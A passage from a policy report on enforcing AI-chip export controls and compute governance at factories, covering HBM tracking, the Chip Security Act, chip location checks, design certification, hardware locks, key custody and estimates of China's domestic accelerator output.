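The 1% tolerance in License Exception HBM would be too generous for this job. For a customer that buys 10 million stacks a year, 1% is 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 eight-stack accelerators. Serial numbers would allow a much tighter check. The industry standard for HBM already provides for a serial number and a date of manufacture that can be read electronically, so packagers could record which stacks went into which accelerator. The manufacture dates might also show whether the memory in a dismantled Ascend was made before the deadline.

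BIS or another neutral body would have to match the memory makers' figures with the packagers'. Samsung both sells memory and packages chips, so SK Hynix and its customers would be reluctant to give it their figures. Memory makers and packagers could each report to officials without seeing the other's data. A second count from the memory makers would also strengthen the production tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten propose, because a packager would find it much harder to keep up false reports.

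### Accelerators that don't need HBM

Some accelerators keep a model's weights in SRAM, which is memory built into the logic die. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The first chip from the American company Groq has only 230 MB, so holding the 70 GB model would take about 300 chips. Cerebras makes a processor from nearly a whole wafer and fits 44 GB on it, so the same model would need two wafers. HBM controls don't affect these designs, but they need far more logic silicon for each model, which makes the companies that sell them more dependent on a foundry.

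Ordinary memory, such as GDDR or the low-power LPDDR used in phones, is cheaper than high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues consider these types unsuitable for leading language models and for serving such models on a large scale. That is broadly right for generating text but too sweeping for processing prompts. A chip can process thousands of prompt tokens together and use each weight many times after reading it once, so arithmetic speed matters more than memory speed. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a processor designed to process prompts, with 128 GB of GDDR7.

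A company with little HBM could save it for generating text and use chips without HBM to read prompts. Extending the memory controls to GDDR and LPDDR would also restrict memory for phones, laptops and games consoles, a burden far greater than the benefit. To control accelerators without HBM, officials would have to rely on the performance limits for finished chips and on the foundry rule, which from 2027 allows some packages without HBM to have more transistors.

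## Enforcing governance features at the factory

Even if a foundry vets its customer perfectly, someone can later resell the accelerators it makes to a banned buyer. Some legislators and researchers therefore want the accelerators themselves to include governance features, such as location checks or usage reports. Factories could refuse to make or finish any accelerator without them. As of early December 2026, no law anywhere appears to require this, and the most advanced American bill on the subject exempts foundries.

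### The Chip Security Act

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want officials to be able to verify where exported AI chips have gone. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By July, senators planned to add it to their annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chip sales and chipmaking equipment, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

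Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval leaders needed and that they expected to release the final defence bill within days. The Act was therefore close to passing, but Congress could still change its wording.

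Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered in the House in June, would require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips sent to a foreign country or moved within one. The mechanism could be a regular audit at the buyer's site, a statement from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips, or a location check over the internet. It doesn't have to be in the chip.

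For a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time t between sending and receiving limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × t ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. That would rule out mainland China if the server were in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without obtaining the key.

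Nvidia can probably track the location of chips it already sells. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill that would require tracking, who recalled Nvidia's staff responding "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster's account fits a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location from communication delays.

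Officials may not interpret Huizenga's text as requiring them to apply the mechanism requirements to a company that fabricates chips, unless the company also designs them. They also may not interpret it as requiring location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or features that could limit what a chip can do, such as a kill switch. The first mechanisms must use techniques already feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which excludes most of what researchers would like factories to build in.

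TSMC would therefore be exempt, but the memory maker SK Hynix would not, because it designs the HBM stacks it makes and the bill covers products in category 3A090, which includes HBM. This is odd, since Congress surely doesn't expect memory to report its location, but the Commerce Department could remove HBM from the definition. The bill has no separate exemption for packagers.

Foundries might still have to supply information. Commerce could keep a record of each covered chip's location and user, and could demand the necessary details from anyone involved in making the chip. This is the closest the bill comes to imposing a duty on factories, but Commerce doesn't have to create the record. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. That seems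 right, since officials would struggle to reconstruct years of missing records.

The bill has also been weakened and its deadlines extended. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version required the first mechanisms within 180 days, while the March 2026 version allowed a year. The March text also required companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, Commerce "may" require such reports. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, and stronger ones might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

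BIS might be able to enforce governance features at the factory through its other export-control powers, which Huizenga's text leaves unchanged. For example, it could let foundries accept an authorized designer's datasheet only if the chip had an approved feature. BIS doesn't appear to have proposed this, and companies would probably object that Congress had just declined to place such a duty on foundries.

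### What a foundry can read in a layout

A foundry that had to check for a feature would start with the tape-out file, which describes the chip as billions of shapes, each with a position and a layer. The file doesn't include the source code that describes the chip's behaviour or the firmware that will control the chip.

Foundries already run software on every layout to check that the shapes are large enough and far enough apart to print. With other standard tools and the customer's permission, they could work out which transistors connect to which. It is much harder to tell what a circuit is for. Memory cells form an obvious regular pattern, but a counter that records computing work looks like any other logic. A foundry could read a mask ROM, a small memory whose contents are part of the chip's wiring, but not software that the designer loads later.

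Foundries therefore need a reference to compare the layout with, but the proposals for international AI agreements include little detail about where it would come from. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspections of chip factories. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) think inspectors could, with significant effort, make sure a factory produces only authorized designs. They put verifying that new chips contain their governance features "to spec" in their lowest category of readiness, which is for measures without working prototypes.

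Hardware-security researchers have studied many of the necessary techniques, but they usually assume that the designer is honest and that the foundry might copy the chip or add something harmful to it. A governance scheme has to guard against a dishonest designer, who knows every detail of the chip and controls its software. Only some of the techniques still work in that situation.

### Certifying the design before tape-out

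A government could require an independent laboratory to certify each accelerator before a foundry makes it. The designer would give the laboratory the source code, the finished layout and the firmware. Engineers there would check that the governance feature works in the source code, then use ordinary design software to confirm that the layout implements that code.

The laboratory would then compute a fingerprint of the layout file with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single shape in the layout gives a completely different number. The laboratory signs the fingerprint, the foundry computes it again at tape-out, and the order goes ahead only if the two match. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 500-gigabyte file takes only a little over eight minutes.

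Foundries don't appear to do this for governance features, although each step uses established tools. Exporting the same layout twice can produce two different fingerprints, because GDSII, a common layout format, records when the file was last modified. The laboratory could avoid this by sending the foundry the exact file it tested. The foundry also has to take the fingerprint before it prepares the layout for manufacturing, because it then adds filler shapes and adjusts the edges of existing shapes so that they print properly.

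Certification would be most burdensome for corrections. Designers often find a fault in the first chips and change a few wiring layers to fix it. The new layout has a new fingerprint, so it needs another certificate. A laboratory could review only the changed part within days, but a slow laboratory would delay every correction. Start-ups would suffer most because they can't work on another product in the meantime.

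A matching fingerprint shows only that the foundry received the right file. To check that it made the right chip, inspectors would need to compare some finished dies with the layout. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. One team made small changes to the layouts, and another tried to find them by comparing the files with electron-microscope images of the chips. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28 nm chip. Modern accelerators have much finer features, so such inspections would be less reliable and more laborious, and would suit occasional samples better than every order.

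### A standard block in every accelerator

Checking would be easier if every accelerator contained the same security block. The foundry could supply the block as a fixed layout for each process node and use its software to confirm that an exact copy was present.

The foundry couldn't simply add the block to a finished chip design, because a modern layout has little spare space and the wires around a new circuit would have to move. The designer would need to leave room for the block early on and connect it to the rest of the chip. At tape-out, the foundry would put the approved version in place. Foundries already do something similar with ready-made circuits when the owners don't want to share the full layouts with designers.

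The block could be small. Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie for security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Each block checks a signed licence and can stop the logic around it. The chip would have 10,000 of them, so that an attacker couldn't free it by disabling just one:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

The design would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, but it exists only on paper. Its blocks would also be scattered across the chip and physically exposed, with no single barrier protecting them.

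Another proposal puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure to monitor all instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip. A single processor would be easier to protect, but a fault in it could defeat the whole scheme. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

Companies have built simpler blocks that give a chip an identity and check its firmware when it starts. One open-source design, OpenTitan, is available in commercial chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed another, Caliptra, for data-centre processors. Both could provide the identity and firmware checks needed by a meter that records how much AI training a chip has done, but neither measures training itself.

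Using the same block everywhere would also spread any flaw in it to every chip. In 2017 researchers discovered that many security chips from Infineon, a German chipmaker, generated weak keys, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Those chips could at least run new software. If a governance block had a fault in its wiring, the foundry would have to change the masks for every affected accelerator, and accelerators already sold would keep the fault.

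A foundry that finds the correct block also can't assume the block works. The designer might connect the meter to a clock signal that never changes, or leave some of the chip's arithmetic units unmeasured. The laboratory would have to check every connection between the block and the rest of the chip.

### Writing an identity during testing

Location checks and usage reports are useless if someone can pass one chip off as another. Each accelerator therefore needs its own secret key, and the factory is the natural place to create it.

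During wafer test, a machine can give a die an identity number by permanently altering tiny fuses on it. The number might record the wafer and the die's position on it, which is enough for counting. A secret key can be created later, at final test, when the whole accelerator is running. It is safest for the chip to generate a random private key that never leaves it. The chip gives the tester only the matching public key, and an authority signs a certificate linking that key to the die's number.

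Manufacturers already do much of this. Every Nvidia H100 has a unique private key in its fuses, and Nvidia certifies the matching public key. The chip can use the private key to prove that it is a genuine H100 and to report which firmware it is running. A location check on Nvidia's chips therefore wouldn't require new hardware from TSMC, but regulators would need an independent party to confirm that each designer's keys are unique and that nobody has kept copies.

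Copied keys are the main weakness. If the factory generates private keys on its own computers and writes them into the chips, anyone who steals those keys can impersonate every chip that uses them. A smuggler could leave a small computer with a copied key in Malaysia to answer location checks while the real chip ran in China. An attacker who has a chip might also extract its key with laboratory equipment, but would have to repeat the work for each chip.

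The identity also has to cover the whole accelerator, because a die's key still works if someone moves the die to another package. The certificate could list the serial numbers of all the dies and memory stacks built into the accelerator, so that an inspector could notice a swap.

### Locking a chip until a registry releases it

The factory could also ship every accelerator locked, so that it won't run. A registry would compare the chip's identity with its certificate and the packager's records, then sign a release message for that chip only. The chip would check the signature and permanently unlock itself. Dies falsely reported as scrap and taken out of the factory would never get a release message.

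In 2008, Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov described EPIC, an early method for stopping dishonest foundries from making extra copies of a chip. It adds gates that give wrong results until someone supplies the right key. They estimated that it would have a negligible effect on speed and power. Other researchers then found ways to work out the keys. In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan and colleagues tested an attack on 441 circuits protected by similar methods and recovered the keys for 418 of them (95%).

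This kind of lock suits governance poorly anyway, because the designer knows where the extra gates are and what the right key is. A lock based on digital signatures is more suitable. The chip contains only the registry's public key, which can check a release message but can't create one, so knowing the whole design doesn't help the designer forge one. The designer would have to build a bypass into the layout, where the certifying laboratory could look for it.

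Commercial products show that such locks are practical. Since 2023 Intel has sold some server processors with built-in functions that customers can pay to switch on later, and the processor checks a signed licence before enabling them. But Intel had a strong reason to make its lock work, while a designer that loses sales because of a lock has less reason to make it strong.

Under a one-time release, Sophgo could still have received its dies from TSMC, but it would have had to show the registry finished accelerators before any of them would run. The release wouldn't restrict what happened afterwards. For continuing control, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include offline licensing and limits on total computation among the tools for a global pause on large training runs. They accept that not all features requiring hardware changes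 are ready.

Any lock would also need reliable administration. At the assumed CoWoS output of about 2 million two-die accelerators a month, a week-long registry outage would create a backlog of nearly half a million of them.

### Putting the circuit in the interposer or the memory

Designers control the compute die, so a security circuit might be more independent of them if it were placed in the interposer beneath that die or in the base die of an HBM stack. A packager or memory maker could then supply the circuit, and the designer would have fewer chances to weaken it.

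An interposer with its own transistors could monitor data passing between the compute dies and the memory. In 2020 Mohammed Nabeel and colleagues designed a system with 64 small processor cores whose interposer checked each core's memory requests against a set of rules. They tested it in simulation and produced a layout, but didn't make the chip. Interposers with transistors can be manufactured, since the French research institute CEA-Leti has built a working one that connects six dies with 96 cores in total.

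Scaling this up to an accelerator would be difficult. The interposer would have to handle several terabytes of data a second. Adding transistors to a layer that is now mostly wiring would also raise its cost and give it more ways to fail. In CoWoS-L, small silicon bridges carry the densest connections, so no single piece of silicon carries all the traffic.

HBM looks more promising because each stack already has a base die, and all its data passes through that die. SK Hynix arranged for TSMC to make the base dies for its HBM4 on a logic process, which leaves more room for extra functions. When an accelerator starts up, the base die could require a certificate from the processor and stay disabled without one. Memory makers would no longer need to guess which chip their stacks were for. Checking only at start-up would avoid slowing the memory during use.

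No memory maker is known to have built such a check for governance. The three suppliers and their customers would probably need to agree on a new standard, and the check would not affect older stacks already in China. Data reads at the base die would also be a poor measure of how much computing a processor did, because one chip may read a number once and use it many times while another reads it again for each use. The check would therefore be better for keeping memory away from uncertified processors than for measuring computation.

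### A production register from the first wafer

A factory can also enforce a limit by keeping good records. A packager's stock check starts with the good dies it receives, so it misses anything that disappears earlier. A production register would begin with the number of wafers the foundry starts:

dies on wafers = dies that pass + dies that fail + dies not yet tested

The foundry already has these figures, and its test machines also map which positions on each wafer passed. Barnett and colleagues rate shipment tracking through manufacturers as ready to use, but put location tracking through secure hardware in their lowest category.

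Cheating is most likely in the "failed" column, because the designer normally supplies the test program and could write one that rejects good dies, then ask for the scrap. Dies that really failed may also be useful, since designers often sell large chips with a few faulty cores switched off. An independent party should therefore watch the foundry destroy failed dies, or retest a sample of them.

The foundry can also compare the reported failures with the rough number of defects its process usually leaves on each wafer. If a large chip has far more failures than others on the same node, that needs an explanation. There could be an innocent one, such as a faulty design, but then the designer should be keen to fix it. The foundry also needs to record wafers that it stores half-finished, because their dies would otherwise appear to be missing.

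### One accelerator from certification to release

Suppose a new company in Taiwan wants 10,000 accelerators, each with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. A law requires every accelerator to have a location key and a meter, and to stay locked until a public registry releases it.

The company sends its source code, layout and starting firmware to a laboratory. Its engineers find that one group of arithmetic units isn't connected to the meter, and the company corrects the layout. The laboratory then signs the fingerprint of the new file. At tape-out the foundry computes the file's fingerprint, finds that it matches, confirms that the standard block is present and starts production. If the fingerprint didn't match, the foundry would stop before making any masks.

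Assume that 60 dies fit on a wafer, 70% of them work and 98% of the finished packages pass. The register would contain these figures:

| Entry in the register | Number |
|---|---|
| Wafers started | 490 |
| Dies on those wafers | 29,400 |
| Dies that pass wafer test | 20,580 |
| Good dies put into packages | 20,408 |
| Good dies left in stock | 172 |
| Packages assembled | 10,204 |
| Packages that pass final test | 10,000 |

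The wafer-test machine gives each good die its number. The packager adds the memory and runs the final test with the certified firmware. Each accelerator creates its private key, answers a practice location check and reports a small, known amount of computing. The packager sends the registry 10,000 public keys and the parts' serial numbers. The registry checks that no number appears twice and that the totals match the foundry's, then signs 10,000 release messages.

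If the company's test program had wrongly rejected six good dies on each wafer, 2,940 good dies would have gone into the scrap, enough for 1,470 accelerators before packaging losses. The foundry could notice that the failure rate was too high, or find working dies when it retested a sample. If it missed them, the lock would still stop the extra accelerators from running, unless the company had found a way around it.

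### A feature that is present but switched off

The company can still cheat without changing the layout. The 10,000 accelerators leave the factory with a working meter, because the packager tested them with the certified firmware. Six months later the company sends its customers an update that stops the chip from sending data to the meter. The fingerprint still matches, the block is still there and the factory's records are all correct.

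Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would reach gamers. In 2021, it accidentally removed the limit on some computers by releasing a test driver that contained internal development code. Nobody had to alter the hardware. Some researchers hope to reuse existing performance counters for governance, but these have a related weakness. Ansari notes that firmware can access them and that Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering.

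A customer might also turn off the meter through the debugging connection that engineers use to examine new chips. The factory normally disables this connection with a fuse before sale, but the test program could leave the fuse untouched. A layout check can't detect this because the fuse looks the same in the file either way. The packager would have to read the fuses of each finished chip and compare them with the certified settings.

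To prevent the firmware trick, the chip could reject any firmware not signed by both the designer and the certifying laboratory. It would also have to reject older versions with known faults. An urgent security fix would have to wait for the laboratory to sign it, perhaps while attackers were already using the fault. If the designer could keep the firmware that controls the governance feature separate, a sensible compromise would be to require the laboratory's signature only for that part.

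Officials would still need to check chips in the field. An accelerator can sign a report of the firmware it is running, which makes frequent remote checks cheap, but a compromised chip might lie. Inspectors could also test random accelerators in data centres. If a share f of the chips has a disabled feature and they test n of them, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the company disabled the meter on 500 of its 10,000 accelerators, testing 59 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one disabled meter, assuming that the test always works and the company can't choose which chips they see. If it disabled only 50, they would need to test about 600 for the same chance.

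Ansari argues that governance hardware should leave evidence when someone breaks it, but doesn't have to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on seals that someone could cut but couldn't easily replace. Detecting tampering is a more realistic aim than preventing it when the adversary is a government, which could open a chip and study it for months. Barnett points out that monitoring can also fail politically if rival governments merely suspect that someone has defeated it. They could then demand to see everything the chips run, or to have the chips switched off under supervision.

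### Trade secrets

Designers would object to showing a laboratory their source code, which reveals far more than a layout. A competitor could learn from the code how the chip handles data and what the company plans next. The risk is greater if a foreign government runs the laboratory, or if its staff later join a rival.

The laboratory could certify less of the design, examining only the standard block and the circuits around it, and let the company keep the rest confidential. But a meter works only if it measures all the important arithmetic, so someone has to check that no units are left unmetered. The company could run approved checking software on its own computers under supervision and send the laboratory only the results and the fingerprint. That protects the source code better, though the inspectors would need to know that nobody had altered the software or given it a different design.

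A simple location check avoids much of this secrecy problem, because the laboratory needs to examine how the chip stores its key and starts its firmware but can ignore how it multiplies numbers. This is a good reason to begin with location checks and leave metering until the technology is ready.

### Who holds the keys

A standard feature would give great power to whoever controls its keys. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could release any number of unrecorded chips. If accelerators needed their licences renewed regularly, a government with the key could also shut down another country's data centres by refusing renewal.

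Master keys sometimes leak. In 2010 someone published the master key for HDCP, a system Intel developed to protect video on its way to a screen, and Intel confirmed that the key was genuine. Anyone could then create device keys that the system would accept. Factories that handle keys are also targets for governments. In 2015 The Intercept reported that American and British intelligence agencies had broken into Gemalto, a large maker of SIM cards, to obtain the keys that protect phone calls. Gemalto concluded that an operation had probably taken place but denied that it had led to a massive theft of keys.

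In July 2025, while Congress was considering location checks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 accelerator. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. A compulsory feature would make such denials less convincing, and foreign customers might prefer a slower chip that the US government couldn't control.

Some of the risk is avoidable. If accelerators generate their own private keys, the factory has no list of keys to steal. If the release is permanent, the registry can delay a new chip but can't switch off one that is already working. The registry could also publish a log of every release, without naming buyers, so outsiders could spot a sudden batch of extra chips.

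It could also split the signing power, so that a release needed signatures from, say, any three of five organisations. If a thief had an independent 5% chance of stealing each organisation's key, the chance of stealing at least three would be about 0.12%. Five agencies of the same government wouldn't be independent, because one order could make them all cooperate. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could each hold a key, since they already have some authority over the factories. But a Chinese buyer would have little reason to trust that group unless China held a key too.

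## Chips made without these suppliers

Rules for TSMC, the HBM makers and their packaging partners can't stop Chinese companies from making accelerators entirely in China. These accelerators are still a small share of world production, measured by computing power. Suppliers subject to US rules helped make about 95% of the new AI computing power in 2025. Accelerators already in data centres are a bigger gap in enforcement, because rules for factories can't change them.

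### What SMIC and Huawei can make

Export controls keep extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, so SMIC makes its most advanced chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines. It has to expose some layers several times, which takes longer and causes more defects. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin accelerators, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than N+3, and Epoch doesn't expect the company to get beyond the 5 nm class this decade.

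In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative.

Good figures for yield are harder to find. ChoZan's *China AI Chips*, a consultancy's overview, gives a reported 20–40% for SMIC's 7 nm process. A single range tells us little, though, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, the yield of a die with area A is

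yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 35% for a 400 mm² die and 18% for a 665 mm² die.

This probably explains why the two dies in Huawei's 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, measure only about 400 mm² each, compared with 665 mm² in the older 910C. A wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies, and 50 of them would work, enough for 25 accelerators. A wafer of 910C dies would provide enough for seven. Each 950 has only two-thirds of a 910C's computing power, but Huawei would still get more than twice as much computing power from each wafer.

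Huawei is also building its own factories. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. Its toolmaker, SiCarrier, copies foreign machines and has raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues also cite reports that factories they believe to be Huawei's could together make more than SMIC in 2026. That looks too optimistic so far, since Epoch still expects Huawei's 950 chip to depend heavily on SMIC.

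### Memory as the limit in 2026

Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Epoch calculates its estimate by adding up the memory Huawei can get.

| Accelerator | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory other than HBM |
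| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

SMIC could make the dies for many more chips. At the yield above, and if 80% of packages work, making all the 950s in the table would take about 4,400 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026. If SMIC also had to make every die for the 910Cs, the total would be about 18% of that capacity.

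Huawei's product range also suggests that HBM is scarce. Half of its output is the 950PR, a prompt-processing accelerator whose memory has half the 910C's bandwidth. A company with plenty of HBM would have little reason to build so many.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the main domestic source of HBM. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds perhaps a tenth as much. Huawei sells the 950DT's memory under its own brand, HiZQ 2.0, but Epoch assumes the stacks come from these two companies or from smugglers.

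Patel and colleagues had predicted that CXMT would make enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which implies 32 to 38 million GB for all Chinese designers. If Huawei got three-quarters of that, as Epoch assumes, its share would be 24 to 29 million GB. That is close to Epoch's estimate of 240,000 accelerators, which would hold 23 million GB at 96 GB each.

The two differ much more on total output. Patel and colleagues forecast about 300,000 Ascends without smuggling, but they left out slower memory and so didn't expect a chip like the 950PR. Half of Huawei's output in 2026 therefore avoids the HBM controls.

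Other analysts put more weight on the foundry. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, notes that the 950 is less powerful than the 910C and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make good AI chips in quantity. Tom's Hardware writes that Huawei's ability to fill its orders for the 950PR depends on SMIC. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that it competes with Huawei and phone makers for the same wafers. Both views can be right. The 950PR doesn't need HBM, so the supply of SMIC's wafers could limit its production while memory limits production of the 950DT.

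The estimates for 2025 differ even more. McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 Chinese AI chips and treats 800,000 as an aggressive case, double the highest public estimate. But Patel and colleagues had published a forecast of 805,000 Ascends three months earlier, and Epoch now estimates 800,000. The Commerce Department figure is hard to believe unless it excludes accelerators with TSMC-made dies.

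### The share of new computing power

Coverage is the share of new AI computing power that passes through at least one bound supplier, meaning a factory with a duty to refuse or report orders:

coverage = C ÷ (C + U)

C is the computing power of new accelerators that a bound supplier helped to make, and U is the computing power of all other new accelerators. Both are measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this unit compares the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second with the number for an Nvidia H100. It ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

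Counting chips would overstate Huawei's share of computing power. In the third quarter of 2025, Huawei accounted for 7.4% of the accelerators in Epoch AI's dataset but only 3.4% of the computing power.

The table adds Epoch's estimates for the first three quarters of 2025 to fourth-quarter figures from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses the same unit.

| Designer | New computing power in 2025 (million H100e) |
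|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.93 |
| Google | 2.84 |
| Amazon | 1.18 |
| AMD | 0.69 |
| Huawei | 0.53 |
| Total | 14.17 |

The four American designers depend on TSMC and the three HBM makers, so all of their 13.64 million H100e counts as covered. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese output, which puts China's total at 0.66 million. Coverage in 2025 was therefore

13.64 ÷ (13.64 + 0.66) ≈ 95.4%

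This cautiously treats every Chinese accelerator as uncovered. Most of Huawei's 2025 accelerators contained Samsung memory, and many had TSMC dies, so the definition, read literally, would include many of them and bring coverage close to 100%. But Huawei had obtained most of those parts before the foundry rule and the HBM controls took effect, so it would be wrong to count them as an enforcement success.

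The low case for 2025 uses the Commerce Department's 200,000 chips and assumes all were 910Cs. The high case is 1.5 times the central estimate, because Epoch says its figures are typically uncertain by about that factor in either direction. For 2026, the table assumes world output grows by a factor of 2.5, the average annual rate since 2024 in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The high case for 2026 uses McGuire's aggressive assumption of 2 million Ascends.

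| Case | Chinese output (million H100e) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, low | 0.15 | 98.9% |
| 2025, central | 0.66 | 95.4% |
| 2025, high | 0.99 | 93.2% |
| 2026, central | 1.1 | 96.9% |
| 2026, high | 1.6 | 95.6% |

Chinese output would have to be several times larger than anyone estimates to bring coverage below 80%. But the roughly 5% that is uncovered is concentrated in China, the main target of US controls. For a treaty that depends on tracking every new accelerator, a million H100e outside the system would be a serious failure.

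Many accelerators can still reach banned buyers when coverage is high. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, nearly equals the total for all the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. The smuggled accelerators count as covered because TSMC made them, and most were probably ordinary orders when they left the factory.

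Legal exports raise the same problem. McGuire calculates that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make itself until at least 2028. Coverage would rise slightly because TSMC makes the H200.

### Accelerators already in use

Epoch's figures add up to about 6.9 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2024, before the foundry rule existed, and about 21 million with 2025's output included. Therefore, only about 64% of the computing power installed at the end of 2025 had passed through one of these suppliers while the rule was in force, compared with 95% of the computing power produced that year.

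A future requirement for governance features would start from much further behind. If world output in 2026 is about 35 million H100e, roughly 57 million will be installed by the end of the year, without any compulsory feature. Suppose that from January 2027 every covered accelerator must have one. After a year, the share of installed computing power with the feature would be

coverage × N ÷ (S + N)

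where S is the installed stock and N is the new output. If output doubled to 70 million H100e and coverage stayed at 95%, the share would be 52%. With another doubling in 2028 it would reach 75%. If output stayed at 35 million instead, the share after one year would be only 36%. New rules therefore spread through the stock quickly only while the industry keeps growing fast.

As the total grows, the older accelerators become a smaller share of it, but their number stays the same. They can run for several years, and 57 million H100e is enough for 5,700 clusters of 10,000. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that is about the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect. Better algorithms also make old hardware more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate,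 a task that takes 30,000 H100s now would take 10,000 a year later.

Finding these chips is mostly a job for inspectors and intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners. Epoch has identified the buildings housing only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. An international agreement could require owners to declare the rest, and a chip designer could add a location check to some chips through a software update.

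The timing of a new rule also matters. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile accelerators before it takes effect, as Chinese companies did with HBM in December 2024.

### Chips on older processes

The US presumption doesn't apply to ordinary 28 nm chips with planar transistors, which foundries in many countries can make. Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, was a 28 nm chip that could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion, so matching that rate would take 22 of these TPUs. Together they would have a power rating of about 1,650 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth.

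A designer could do better at 28 nm today, with a larger die and newer ideas, but couldn't make up for such a large difference. An old-process cluster equal to 10,000 H100s might need over 100,000 chips, and the networking and electricity would make it expensive to run and hard to hide. Leaving 28 nm chips out of the foundry rule is reasonable for now, but will become riskier if dangerous AI systems need much less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret chip factories would then become feasible, since they wouldn't need to make frontier accelerators, but think small hidden data centres would be a problem sooner.

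The equipment in older factories is a more immediate concern. Patel and colleagues point out that one of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, the NXT:1980, can print 7 nm chips, yet export rules allow it into China and even into some SMIC plants. A factory that officials have approved for older chips could therefore add to China's advanced capacity.

### New foundries

Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese start-up, is building a foundry in Hokkaido and plans to mass-produce 2 nm chips from 2027. Samsung is preparing a large plant in Texas, and Intel wants outside customers for its newest processes. Each could make accelerator dies that TSMC would otherwise have made.

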